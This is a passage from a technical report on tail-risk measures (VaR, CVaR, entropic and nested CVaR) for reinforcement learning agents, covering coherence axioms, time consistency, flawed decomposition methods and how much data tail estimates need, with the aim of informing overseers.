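$$\rho_\gamma(Z) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\gamma Z}\big]$$

As $\gamma$ rises from zero, the figure moves from the mean toward the worst possible return. For B it is 8.6 at $\gamma = 0.01$, −48.9 at 0.1 and −84.1 at 1. The measure satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance but not the other two axioms.

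The lack of subadditivity matters when an overseer adds figures up. If two agents each take action B, their figures of −48.9 sum to −97.8. That total is correct if they succeed and fail independently. If they always fail together, the true figure for the pair is −136.9, so the sum understates the danger from a shared hazard. The lack of homogeneity matters when designers rescale rewards, which they often do to make training easier. If a designer divides all rewards by 10 and leaves $\gamma$ at 0.1, B's figure becomes 0.86, equivalent to 8.6 on the old scale, so the overseer no longer sees the warning of −48.9 even though the danger is unchanged.

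Mean-variance, which Majumdar and Pavone call very popular in robotics, subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. It breaks monotonicity. In their example, two controllers face four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4, so the second is never better and sometimes worse. Yet with a weight of 1 on the variance, mean-variance ranks the second controller higher because its costs vary less. Mean-variance also breaks homogeneity and subadditivity. Majumdar and Pavone list it as failing translation invariance too, but this is a slip, because adding a constant moves the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

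The table applies these measures to B and to action C, which returns 12 with probability 95% and −28 with probability 5%. An action that always returns 10 would get 10 in every row.

| Figure | Axioms it breaks | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | 10 | 10 |
| 5% VaR | subadditivity | 12 | −28 |
| 5% CVaR | none | −28 | −28 |
| Half mean, half 5% CVaR | none | −9 | −9 |
| Exponential weights, $a = 20$ | none | −21.0 | −13.3 |
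| Entropic, $\gamma = 0.1$ | homogeneity, subadditivity | −48.9 | −1.0 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | monotonicity, homogeneity, subadditivity | −9.6 | 2.4 |

VaR ranks the two actions in the wrong order for anyone worried about the loss of 88. The entropic measure separates them most sharply, although it is not coherent. The mean satisfies every coherence axiom but doesn't describe the tail. Coherence therefore rules out some bad figures but doesn't guarantee that a figure is cautious.

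### The case for coherence in robotics

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should use a narrower class of coherent measures. They start from the two figures that robotics used most, the average and the worst case. Passengers would not be reassured that a self-driving car doesn't crash on average, and a car that plans for the worst case will never leave the garage. Engineers can aim for something in between by raising the penalties for bad outcomes by hand, but this easily turns into what the paper calls "cost function hacking", which can lead to irrational behaviour. The axioms are meant to define the reasonable middle ground.

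They add two axioms to the original four. Law invariance requires that two returns with the same distribution get the same figure. Any figure an overseer reads off a learned return distribution meets this requirement automatically. Comonotone additivity requires that if two returns always rise and fall together, the figure for their total is the sum of their separate figures, with no credit for diversification. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, which are the spectral measures. This is a good argument for using CVaR as the building block, if one accepts the axioms.

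Majumdar and Pavone have doubts about some of these axioms. Subadditivity makes sense for two robots that can work separately. But a humanoid robot might have one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from its target. It can't do one task without the other, so it is unclear what the sum of two separate risks would mean. The paper leaves open whether such low-level control needs subadditivity or comonotone additivity.

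Their argument also assumes that costs are in money, which is seldom true in reinforcement learning. A deposit of 28 dollars has a meaning outside the robot, but a CVaR of −28 points may have none, whatever axioms it satisfies, if a designer tuned the reward scale until training worked.

### Scale, level and shape

Föllmer and Weber regard homogeneity as the least convincing axiom. Under a coherent measure, an acceptable gamble remains acceptable at any size. For example, an action that returns 5 with probability 99% and −10 with probability 1% has a 5% CVaR of 2, so an alarm set to trigger below zero would not go off. Multiplying every return by 1,000 raises the possible loss to 10,000, but it also raises the CVaR to 2,000, so the action looks safer. The entropic measure with $\gamma = 0.1$ falls from 4.7 to about −9,954, so it reacts to scale, but it also depends on the units. It belongs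 to the broader class of convex risk measures, which Föllmer and Weber prefer. These keep the benefit of diversification but do not require homogeneity.

The level is arbitrary too. Rockafellar and Uryasev mention 90%, 95% and 99% as the commonly used confidence levels, which correspond to the worst 10%, 5% and 1% of outcomes. They give no reason for these levels, although B's CVaR falls from −8 at 90% to −88 at 99%. Spectral measures require choosing a whole curve instead of a level, which is harder. *Spectral risk measures and the choice of risk aversion function* (2007) noted that users had very little guidance on choosing the curve, and found that weightings based on power utility functions, a respectable family, could behave perversely.

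A single figure also loses the shape of the distribution. The 5% CVaR doesn't distinguish B from C in the table, even when mixed with the mean. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) offers a partial remedy for investors, who can limit CVaR at several levels at once to control more of the distribution.

### When the reader is a person

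Mazzoni, a statistician at the University of Hagen, distinguishes two uses of a risk measure. It can measure risk, as a thermometer measures temperature, or it can model how much a decision maker dislikes risk. An optimiser, a program that searches for the action with the best figure, needs a model of that dislike, because it has to rank all actions by one number and that number must include every relevant preference. An overseer already has preferences and needs a measurement of the risk.

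The objection about shape is much weaker because a report can include more than one figure. CVaR at 1% is −88 for B and −28 for C, so adding that figure is enough to tell them apart, and CVaRs at every level together contain the whole distribution. The arbitrary choice of level also matters less to someone who can compare several, but it remains a full objection when a single threshold triggers an alarm.

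Moghimi and Ku also criticise CVaR for ignoring good outcomes, a fault known as "blindness to success". This can mislead an agent that maximises only CVaR, but it isn't a problem for a person who also sees the mean. CVaR appealed to investors largely because it is easy to optimise, but that doesn't matter to someone who only reads the figure.

An optimiser that can set its own stakes would enlarge the gamble with the CVaR of 2 without limit, since doubling the stakes doubles the CVaR. A person would presumably balk at a possible loss of 10,000, but only if the report shows it. One remedy is to print a deep quantile or the worst predicted return next to the CVaR, and to set a separate limit on that figure in units the overseer understands.

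An optimiser is also more dangerous than a person when a figure leaves out some dangers, because it searches for actions that score well and will find the ones with those dangers. An agent trained to maximise its 5% VaR has a reason to choose B over a guaranteed 10, and to accept any other hazard rarer than 5% in exchange for a small gain. An agent trained on the mean will take such risks only when they raise its average return. A VaR report is therefore least trustworthy when the agent was trained on the same VaR.

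Monotonicity is the axiom an overseer needs most, because a report that rates an action worse for its chance of a windfall will direct the overseer to the wrong actions. Subadditivity matters a great deal to someone responsible for a fleet, but hardly at all to someone watching one agent perform one task. For a single agent, VaR's main fault is that it ignores how large losses are beyond its threshold, which none of the four axioms rules out.

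## Theory: tail risk over a sequence of decisions

An agent that acts many times has a return distribution for the whole task and another from each state along the way, so someone has to choose where to apply the risk measure. Different choices can give very different figures that are all called "10% CVaR".

### Static and nested CVaR

Suppose a task has two independent steps and no discounting. Each step has a 10% chance of losing 1 and otherwise returns 0. The total return is 0 with probability 81%, −1 with probability 18% and −2 with probability 1%. The worst 10% of runs are the 1% at −2 and another 9% at −1, so their average return is −1.1. This average is the static CVaR, which is computed once, from the start, on the total return.

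Nested CVaR works backwards. At the second step, the worst 10% of outcomes are all losses, so the CVaR there is −1. The calculation then replaces the second step with this figure and takes the CVaR again at the first step, where the worst 10% are also losses. The result is −2:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R_1 + R_2)}_{\text{static: } -1.1} \qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(R_1 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R_2 \mid S_1)\big)}_{\text{nested: } -2}$$

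Here $S_1$ is the state after the first step. The gap widens as the task gets longer.

| Steps | Static 10% CVaR | Nested 10% CVaR | Chance of a return as low as the nested figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 10% |
| 2 | −1.1 | −2 | 1% |
| 10 | −2.85 | −10 | 1 in 10 billion |

The difference comes from the limits on the adversary in the dual form of CVaR. For the static figure, it can make any complete run at most 10 times as likely. For the nested figure, it can multiply an outcome's probability by up to 10 at every step, so over two steps it can raise the chance of a double loss from 1% to 100%.

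Nested CVaR isn't always more cautious than static CVaR. Suppose a coin flip sends a car down one of two roads. The first road always returns −20. The second returns 0 with probability 99% and −100 with probability 1%, so its 10% CVaR is −10. The nested CVaR for the trip is −20, because the worst 10% of a coin flip between −20 and −10 is all −20. But the worst 10% of trips consists of the 0.5% that return −100 and another 9.5% that return −20, so the static CVaR is −24. Lim and Malik show the same thing with small examples, and conclude that nested CVaR is hard to interpret and can be too optimistic or too conservative, depending on the case.

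The names add to the confusion. Lim and Malik call the nested version "dynamic CVaR". *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning researchers use "dynamic" and "nested" interchangeably, although a dynamic risk measure is formally any sequence of figures over time, nested or not. An overseer who reads "10% CVaR" therefore has to know whether it refers to the worst 10% of runs or to bad luck at every step.

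### A plan that looks wrong halfway through

Static CVaR is easier to explain, but it is time-inconsistent. A plan that has the best CVaR at the start can later have a worse CVaR than an alternative, even if nothing has happened that the plan didn't allow for.

An example from Lim and Malik, with concrete numbers added, shows this. An agent attempts a task. Each attempt has an 80% chance of success, which returns 100 and ends the run. If the first attempt fails, the agent can either accept a certain return of 5 or try once more, with a return of 0 if it fails again.

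| Plan after a failure | Returns, seen from the start | 10% CVaR at the start | 10% CVaR after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 0 (4%) or 100 (96%) | 60 | 0 |
| Accept 5 | 5 (20%) or 100 (80%) | 5 | 5 |

Trying again after a failure is far better when judged from the start, but looks worse once the failure has happened. Both figures are correct. From the start, two failures in a row have a 4% chance, so they fill only part of the worst 10% of outcomes. After the first failure, a second has a 20% chance, which is enough to fill all of the worst 10%.

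This is a problem for an overseer who approves the plan because its CVaR is 60. In one run out of five, the CVaR later drops to 0. If the overseer would always respond by ordering the agent to accept a return of 5, the CVaR at the start was 5 rather than 60, because the return depends partly on what the overseer does.

The two views can be reconciled by changing the CVaR level at the second decision. Only 20% of runs reach that decision, and all the others return 100, so the worst 10% of all runs can be read as the worst half of those that reach it. At the 50% level, trying again has a CVaR of 60 and accepting 5 has a CVaR of 5, which agrees with the original plan. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), which trains agents to offset financial risks, cites a 2016 proof by Godin that a suitable sequence of levels exists in general, under some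 technical conditions. Because the sequence is hard to derive, the paper treats static CVaR as a plan the agent commits to in advance.

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives the formal condition for consistency. If two plans have the same result today, and one plan's risk figure tomorrow will be at least as good as the other's whatever happens in between, then its figure today must also be at least as good. The example violates this condition because trying again has the better figure at the start, even though accepting 5 has the better figure after a failure and the two plans are equal after a success.

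### Exponential utility

Howard and Matheson studied sequential decisions under exponential utility in 1972, long before CVaR existed. The entropic measure, which comes from this utility, avoids the reversal because an exponential turns a sum into a product. With the strength of risk aversion written as $\beta$, since $\gamma$ is the discount factor here, the measure satisfies

$$\rho_\beta(R_1 + R_2) = \rho_\beta\big(R_1 + \rho_\beta(R_2 \mid S_1)\big)$$

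The left side is the static figure and the right side is the nested one. In the task with two possible losses of 1, setting $\beta = 3$ gives −0.36 for each step, and both calculations give −0.71 for the total. In the retry example, trying again is the better choice both at the start and after a failure when $\beta = 0.1$, while accepting 5 is better at both points when $\beta = 1$.

An agent that follows this measure also doesn't need to remember its past gains and losses. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) proves this for hedging, where an early loss doesn't change the trades that follow.

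*Dynamic risk measures* (2010) cites a proof that the entropic measure with constant risk aversion is the only convex risk measure that is both time-consistent and law-invariant, meaning that it depends only on the distribution of the total. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) gives a version without the convexity condition, in which the family includes the mean, the worst case and risk-seeking variants. Both results assume that the measure responds to any loss that has a positive probability. An overseer therefore has to choose between a CVaR that describes the worst 10% of runs and a figure that never reverses.

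The entropic measure depends on the units of the reward, as the previous section showed, and it loses its time consistency when rewards are discounted. The original plan discounts the return from step $t$ onward by $\gamma^t$, so it effectively applies a risk aversion of $\beta\gamma^t$ to that return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 37% of $\beta$ after 100 steps. An agent that applies the full $\beta$ at every step will again depart from the plan. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2017) reports that practical applications of the entropic measure have proven problematic, and uses nested coherent measures instead.

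### Nesting, or remembering the reward so far

Nested measures are time-consistent because each step's figure is computed from the next step's. They also obey an equation like Bellman's, so an agent can learn them by bootstrapping. In the retry example, the nested 10% CVaR is 5 for accepting 5 and 0 for trying again, both at the start and after a failure. An agent that follows the nested measure therefore accepts 5 at the start, which gives it a static CVaR of 5 when it could have had 60. Moghimi and Ku also object that computing how to improve a policy under a nested measure requires a model of how the environment changes from state to state, which many agents don't have.

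The alternative is to keep static CVaR and give the agent a memory. In 2011 Bäuerle and Ott built a method on the threshold formula for CVaR from the previous section. For a fixed threshold $s$, maximising CVaR means minimising the average amount by which the total return falls short of $s$. The shortfall depends on the total, so the agent needs to know what it has already earned. The method adds one number to the state, the return still needed to reach the threshold, and updates it after each reward $r$:

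$$s \leftarrow \frac{s - r}{\gamma}$$

After finding the best policy for a given threshold, the method sets a new threshold at the chosen quantile of that policy's returns, then repeats both steps. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same approach, without discounting, for agents that learn their rewards from people's judgements.

In the retry example, the 10% quantile of the better plan is 100. A failed first attempt earns nothing, so the agent still needs 100 to reach that quantile. Trying again falls short by 20 on average and accepting 5 falls short by 95, so the agent tries again, as planned.

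In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) extended the idea from CVaR to many goals that depend on the whole return distribution. They defined the agent's stock as the reward collected so far plus an adjustable starting amount, and showed that the state and stock together are enough to choose the best action for these goals. They combined this method with QR-DQN and trained a single agent to finish the Atari game Pong with any score they requested within a range. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) extends the approach to other forms of discounting.

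An overseer may find such an agent's behaviour strange. If it has done so badly that no possible outcome can reach the threshold, minimising the average shortfall is the same as maximising the average return, so the agent stops being cautious. The effect of good fortune is less obvious. Lim and Malik say that an agent that has collected a lot of reward can take riskier actions, while Moghimi and Ku say that it becomes more cautious. Both can be right, because an agent well above its threshold is not penalised for small gambles, and the only outcomes that still count are the very rare, very bad ones that would take it below the threshold.

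### A popular shortcut that fails

The amount still needed can be any number, which makes it awkward to store and learn. In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. Their starting point was a correct formula for the CVaR of a fixed policy. If the task begins in state $s$ with probability $p_s$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\zeta} \sum_s \zeta_s\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(Z \mid s)$$

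The adversary chooses new probabilities $\zeta_s$ for the states, each at most $1/\alpha$ times the original. The more weight it puts on a state, the higher the risk level in that state. To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues let the agent choose the best action separately for each state and risk level, inside the minimum. Many later papers adopted the method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles.

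Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this last step is wrong. Their counterexample has two equally likely states and a risk level of 50%. In the first state, the agent can choose a certain return of 0 or a gamble that returns −50 with probability 40% and 100 with probability 60%. In the second, the return is always 10.

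There are only two policies to compare. With the certain 0, the worst half of runs return 0, so the CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs at −50 and another 30% at 10, so the CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the shortcut gives 4.

The error arises because the adversary in CVaR responds to the agent's policy, whereas in the shortcut the adversary commits first and the agent responds. If the adversary puts all its weight on the first state, the risk level there becomes 100%, and CVaR at that level is the average. The gamble averages 40, so the agent switches to it. If the adversary puts only 40% of the weight there, the agent switches back to the certain 0 and gets 6. The adversary's best compromise is a weight of 60%, which gives 4 either way. A real agent can't switch like this, because it isn't told which probabilities an imaginary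 adversary has chosen. Using a finer grid of risk levels doesn't fix the error.

The shortcut can also choose the wrong action. In a second example, again at the 50% level, it computes a CVaR of 100 for a policy whose true CVaR is 0, and it never selects a third action that would achieve 50. Hau and colleagues showed that such a mistake can occur at any level strictly between 0 and 1, and that the resulting loss has no upper limit.

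Hau and colleagues found a worse fault in a similar method for entropic value at risk (EVaR). EVaR is similar to CVaR, but it limits the adversary's total distortion of the probabilities, measured by relative entropy, instead of the distortion for each outcome. The published formula was wrong even for evaluating a fixed policy. In their example, which involves no decisions, a run returns 1 or 0 with equal probability. At the 75% level, the formula gives 0.33, while the true EVaR is about 0.14. They supplied a formula that is correct for evaluating fixed policies but, like the one for CVaR, fails when used to choose a policy.

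For VaR, the same kind of shortcut works. To keep the return above some target in all but 10% of runs, an agent can divide the permitted 10% of failures among the states and then do as well as possible in each. The agent chooses this division itself, so there is no opponent whose order of moves matters. The VaR formula has a maximum where CVaR's has a minimum, and two maximisations can be done in either order. This is unfortunate for risk reporting, because the measure that is easiest to optimise correctly ignores how large the losses in the tail are. The proof doesn't affect methods that track the reward so far, which remain correct for CVaR.

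### Why the reported tail looks too good

Hau and colleagues showed that the CVaR shortcut fails, but did not establish exactly when. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, looked for the cause in the simpler task of evaluating one given policy. They considered policies whose actions depend on the running risk level as well as the state, as the shortcut's policies do. They proved that the value reported for such a policy is never below the true static CVaR but can be above it, so any error makes the tail look better than it is.

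In the example with a reported value of 100 and a true value of 0, the worst half of runs are exactly those that pass through one state. A correct calculation would count those runs in full, which means setting the risk level in that state to 100%. But at that level the policy would take a different action from the one it actually takes. The calculation therefore can't give full weight to the runs that actually occur, and it uses a milder set of probabilities instead. Godbout and Durand proved that the reported value is exact if and only if the risk levels needed to describe the worst runs would also lead the policy to take the actions in those runs. Policies that depend only on the state always meet this condition, because the risk level doesn't affect their actions.

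Godbout and Durand also ruled out a single trained policy that is optimal for every starting level. Such a policy was one of the method's main attractions, because Chow and colleagues had hoped it would let a user adjust caution without retraining. In the same example, starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to a running level of 50% in the critical state, but each requires a different action there. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. They could detect an overstatement only by separately calculating the policy's static CVaR, so a figure from this kind of method needs a check against complete runs before an overseer relies on it.

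### Picking the best CVaR at every step

The cautious IQN agents described earlier took the action with the best predicted CVaR in each state. This common rule can fail in both ways Lim and Malik identified, by missing the best static CVaR or the best nested CVaR.

The retry example shows the first failure. After a failed attempt, the rule takes the 5 because retrying has a CVaR of only 0. The critic learns to predict this choice, so the CVaR at the start is 5 instead of 60. For the second failure, suppose the agent must choose at the start between a certain 5 and two attempts, with no decision in between. The predicted return from the two attempts is 0 with probability 4% and 100 otherwise, which gives a CVaR of 60, so the rule chooses them. Their nested CVaR is 0, so an agent that maximised nested CVaR would take the 5.

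A milder version occurs in ordinary tasks. Lim and Malik tested a task with three decisions, each between a riskier reward (mean 1, standard deviation 1) and a safer one (mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.4). Good and bad luck partly cancel over three steps, so for CVaR levels above about 63%, the best fixed policy takes the riskier reward every time. When the last step is considered alone, the riskier reward has the better CVaR only above about 83%. Between these levels, the step-by-step rule therefore chooses the safer reward at the last step, even though the riskier one is better for the task as a whole.

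This fault is in how the agent chooses actions, not in the critic's estimates. If the policy has settled and the critic has learned its return distribution correctly, the 5 in the retry example is the true CVaR of what the agent will do, so the overseer gets an accurate report even though a better policy was available.

Lim and Malik's remedy keeps the learned distribution but chooses actions by their expected shortfall below a running threshold, as Bäuerle and Ott did. With one distribution per state, this is sound only if the best policy depends on the state alone, and they left open whether training always converges. Moghimi and Ku alternate between training the policy to maximise the average of a function of the total return and recomputing that function from the learned distribution at the initial state. For CVaR, the function penalises shortfalls below a threshold, and other functions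 handle the other spectral risk measures.

Other methods learn from complete runs instead of the critic's tail. The basic version collects a batch, keeps the worst 10% and adjusts the policy to improve them, which wastes the other 90%. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes several ways to use more of the data. Return capping, for example, limits the total return to the target quantile and rewards each step by the change in the capped running total, so that ordinary training on the average return works toward the CVaR goal. The paper's own method adds VaR, averaged over all levels in the tail, to the training objective. That average equals CVaR, so the goal stays the same, but the VaR term has a valid Bellman equation and the method can learn it from every run. The paper restricts the agent to policies that depend only on the state, which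 are easier to train but may not include the best one.

### Which figure to show in the middle of a task

An overseer who may halt the agent should see the static CVaR of the return from the current state onwards, under the agent's actual policy. A distributional critic estimates the distribution of that return, so no risk-level shortcut is needed. The figure's label should be something like "average of the worst 10% of outcomes from here on". The critic also has to receive every input that affects the agent's choices. An agent that tracks a threshold may take risks on one visit to a state and avoid them on the next, and a critic that doesn't receive the threshold will mix the two return distributions into one that matches neither.

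This figure should exclude rewards already collected. Suppose an agent has earned 40 and is about to take action B, whose 5% CVaR is −28. The CVaR for the whole task is 12, so an alarm set at zero would not go off if it used the total. But the agent would also keep the 40 if it stopped, so the risk of taking action B is the same as if it had earned nothing.

The total is the right figure when there is a limit on the whole task, such as a budget for damage or fuel. It is easy to compute, because CVaR respects shifts and changes of scale:

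$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{total} \mid \text{history}) = \text{discounted reward so far} + \gamma^t\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{remaining return})$$

Ávila Pires and colleagues use the same relation in current units, and call stock plus remaining return an "anytime proxy" for the total. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two scales differ by a factor of about 2.7 after 100 steps, so a screen that shows both figures has to convert one of them.

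A nested figure can appear beside these as a stress test, with a label such as "if luck is bad at every step". It shouldn't be labelled "worst 10%". Over a long task, it may come close to the worst possible outcome and stop distinguishing between policies.

The static figure will still change during a task in ways that look like bad news. When an overseer approves the retry plan at a CVaR of 60, the screen could also show a 20% chance that the figure will fall to 0 after the first attempt. The overseer can then decide in advance whether to let the agent try again. If they decide against a retry, the figure to use for approval is 5 instead of 60.

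## Theory: how well the tail can be learned from data

A correctly defined risk figure is still wrong if the critic has learned the wrong distribution. For a fixed policy, this error can have two sources. The first is the critic's limited number of quantiles or grid points, which makes bootstrapping settle at a fixed point that differs from the true return distribution. The second is limited data, which gives the agent only an estimate of that fixed point. More data reduces only the second error, while more quantiles reduce the first but can increase the second.

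### The error that remains with unlimited data

Rowland and colleagues, who proved that quantile learning converges, also bounded the distance between its fixed point and the truth. With $m$ quantiles, the order-1 Wasserstein error in any state is at most

$$\frac{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}{2m(1-\gamma)}$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the return from always getting the largest possible reward, and $V_{\min}$ is the return from always getting the smallest. Rounding a distribution to $m$ equal shares moves its quantiles by at most $(V_{\max} - V_{\min})/2m$ on average. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from summing the discounted rounding errors from all later steps.

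If rewards lie between −1 and 2 and $\gamma = 0.9$, returns lie between −10 and 20 and the bound is $150/m$. With 200 quantiles the bound is 0.75, which is small on a scale of 30. The guarantee for the tail is much weaker. All of the error could fall in the worst 5% of outcomes, and the 5% CVaR would then be off by 20 times as much, or 15. Guaranteeing the CVaR to within 1 would take 3,000 quantiles. The bound is a worst case, and Rowland and colleagues show that it tightens if only the early steps are random. If everything is deterministic after five steps, the bound in this example falls by 59%.

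The bound concerns the average gap between quantiles. The largest gap generally doesn't shrink as $m$ grows, as action B from the first section shows. B returns −88 in exactly 2% of cases and 12 otherwise. A critic with 51 quantiles can give the loss a probability of 1/51, about 1.96%, or 2/51, but not 2%. If it uses 1/51, the closer value, it predicts 12 between the 1.96% and 2% levels, where the true quantile is −88, an error of 100. Unless $m$ is a multiple of 50, there is always a range of levels with this error. The range narrows with more quantiles, so the average error falls, but the largest error stays at 100.

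This particular fault is mostly harmless, since few overseers will ask for the 1.98% quantile. Bootstrapping can cause worse ones.

### Quantiles that copy themselves

Rowland and colleagues give an example with two states. Each step earns 2 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the agent moves between them at random, with $\gamma = 0.9$. With only two quantiles, the critic assigns a probability of one half to a return of 20 from the first state. The agent could get 20 only by staying in the first state forever, which has probability zero.

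The top estimate is stuck at 20 because, if the agent stays where it is, the target is also 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. With 100 quantiles, the learned curve fits the true one very well, although one estimate is still at 20. With only a few quantiles, the lower estimates bootstrap from the top one and become too high as well. A coarse critic can therefore make the lower tail look too good because of an error in the top estimate.

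Rowland and colleagues don't work out what happens at the low end, but it follows from the same update rule. Suppose that each state repeats with probability 51%. (At exactly 50% there is a tie, and the estimate can settle anywhere in an interval that starts at −10.) Let $\theta_1$ be the lowest of the $m$ estimates in the bad state, the one that earns −1. It represents the quantile at level $1/(2m)$. Its own copy, $-1 + 0.9\,\theta_1$, carries a probability of $0.51/m$ among the targets, which is slightly more than $1/(2m)$. The quantile at that level can't be higher than the copy, so

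$$\theta_1 \le -1 + 0.9\,\theta_1, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \theta_1 \le -10$$

No return is below −10, so the lowest estimate is exactly −10 for every $m$.

With 50 quantiles, an overseer would read this as the 1% quantile. But the chance that the first eight rewards are all −1 is 0.51^7, or 0.9%. In more than 99% of runs, a reward of 2 arrives within eight steps and raises the return to at least −10 + 3 × 0.9^7, about −8.6. The true 1% quantile is therefore no lower than −8.6. The same argument works for other numbers of quantiles.

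| Quantiles | Level of the lowest one | Critic's figure | True quantile is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | −10 | −8.57 |
| 500 | 0.1% | −10 | −9.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.01% | −10 | −9.31 |

The figures converge only because the true quantile moves towards −10 at rarer levels. Using a hundred times as many quantiles roughly halves the guaranteed gap.

### A repeated hazard that disappears

The locked quantile at −10 is too pessimistic, which is the safer error for an overseer, but the same rounding can also make the estimate miss a danger completely. For example, a machine might receive zero reward at every step unless it has an accident, which has a 0.2% chance of happening at each step, gives a reward of −100 and ends the run. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the average return is about −17. The chance of an accident within 26 steps is 5%, so the true 5% quantile is about −78 and the 5% CVaR is about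 −89.

In a critic with 200 quantiles, the lowest is at the 0.25% level. The accident makes up only 0.2% of the targets at each update, so even the lowest estimate comes from the other 99.8%, in which no accident has happened yet. Those targets are the critic's own estimates for the same state multiplied by 0.99, so repeated updates shrink every estimate to 0, the fixed point. The critic's 5% CVaR is therefore 0, even though the machine will almost certainly have an accident if it runs for long enough.

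With 300 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.17%, which is below the chance of an accident in one step, so the critic's estimate includes the accident. Its 5% CVaR is then −93, close to the true value. The threshold is 250 quantiles, where $1/(2m)$ equals the chance of an accident in one step. The number of quantiles needed therefore depends on the risk per step, not the risk over the whole run, and agents that act many times a second have very small risks per step. These figures are for the exact quantile rule, and the smoothed loss that many agents use would give different ones.

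C51 would still represent the accident if its grid reached down to −100, because its splitting step keeps the mean correct. That step also makes the learned distribution too wide, so Rowland and colleagues suggest quantiles for environments whose transitions are mostly deterministic. This advice is sensible for average error, but the machine in this example is 99.8% deterministic at every step, and the remaining 0.2% is what an overseer needs to know about.

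### Events that the data do not contain

An event with a probability of 0.1% per episode has a 37% chance of not occurring in 1,000 independent episodes, since 0.999^1000 = 0.37. It takes about 3,000 episodes to reduce this chance to 5%. Even then, the event occurs only about three times on average, which is too few to estimate its probability well. An estimate with a relative standard error of 10% needs about 100 occurrences, and therefore about 100,000 episodes.

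Practising in the dangerous state helps an agent learn the tail. Suppose one episode in ten takes a robot across a wet floor, where it falls 1% of the time. In 1,000 episodes it crosses the floor about 100 times, and there is again a 37% chance that it never falls. If a simulator can start the robot on the wet floor 1,000 times, the chance of never seeing a fall is 0.004%. Bootstrapping then propagates the estimated risk to earlier states, so the critic can predict a fall in situations from which the robot has never gone on to fall.

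Most sample-size theorems assume a simulator, called a generative model, that supplies $n$ samples for every combination of state and action. For an agent that learns only from its own experience, the relevant $n$ for a dangerous state is the number of times the agent has been in it, and those visits may make up a tiny fraction of its training data.

### How much data a return distribution needs

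Zhang and colleagues studied a simple method with a generative model. It counts how often each state follows each action, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities and calculates the return distribution that they imply. The data it needs depend on how one measures the error. The order-$p$ Wasserstein distance raises the gaps between quantiles to the power $p$ before averaging them, so a higher order gives more weight to the largest gaps. For an error of $\varepsilon$, their bound on the size of the dataset grows as

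$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{2p}(1-\gamma)^{2p+2}}$$

Halving the error takes 4 times as much data for order 1, 16 times as much for order 2 and 64 times as much for order 3. The guarantee requires more data as the measure gets closer to the largest single error.

They also have a result for the largest error in a cumulative probability, such as the probability of a return below −50. Under mild conditions, halving that error takes only 4 times as much data. The result would suit an alarm that sounds when a bad outcome has a probability above 5%. It is less useful for rare events, because the error is in absolute terms. If the probabilities are accurate to within 1 percentage point, an event with a true probability of 0.1% could be estimated at anything from 0% to 1.1%.

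Zhang and colleagues' bound for order 1 grows faster than the data needed to learn the mean, which grow only as $1/(1-\gamma)^3$. Rowland, Wenliang and colleagues closed this gap in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*. Their method also counts transitions, then solves linear equations for the distribution on a fixed grid like C51's. They proved that, up to logarithmic factors, it learns the return distribution from no more data than the best possible method needs to learn the mean.

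For tail risk, this conclusion depends on a fine enough grid. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the proof requires at least $4/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2) + 1$ points to guarantee an average error of at most $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, returns run from 0 to 10, and C51's 51 points would guarantee only that the average error is at most about 2.8. Reducing that bound to 0.1 would take 40,001 points. Adding points takes more computing time but no more data.

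The other qualification is that the theorem bounds the average error over the whole distribution. As with the fixed-point bound, the error in the 5% CVaR can be 20 times larger. Because data requirements grow with the square of the accuracy, guaranteeing the 5% CVaR through this theorem takes 400 times as much data as guaranteeing the mean to the same accuracy, and the 1% CVaR takes 10,000 times as much. These multiples overstate the data needed in practice. Estimating the 5% CVaR directly from complete runs would take roughly 20 times as many runs as estimating the mean, because only one run in 20 falls in the tail.

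### Why extreme quantiles are noisier

Three papers from 2026 study how well quantile critics can be learned from finite data. They all assume a small problem with finitely many states and actions, a separate set of estimates for each state, a fixed policy and a generative model. They also assume that in every state, any reward between the smallest and the largest is possible, with a probability density that has no spikes.

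*Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* builds a model from $n$ samples per state and action and computes the quantile fixed point of that model. With high probability, the largest error in any quantile, compared with the true fixed point, is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

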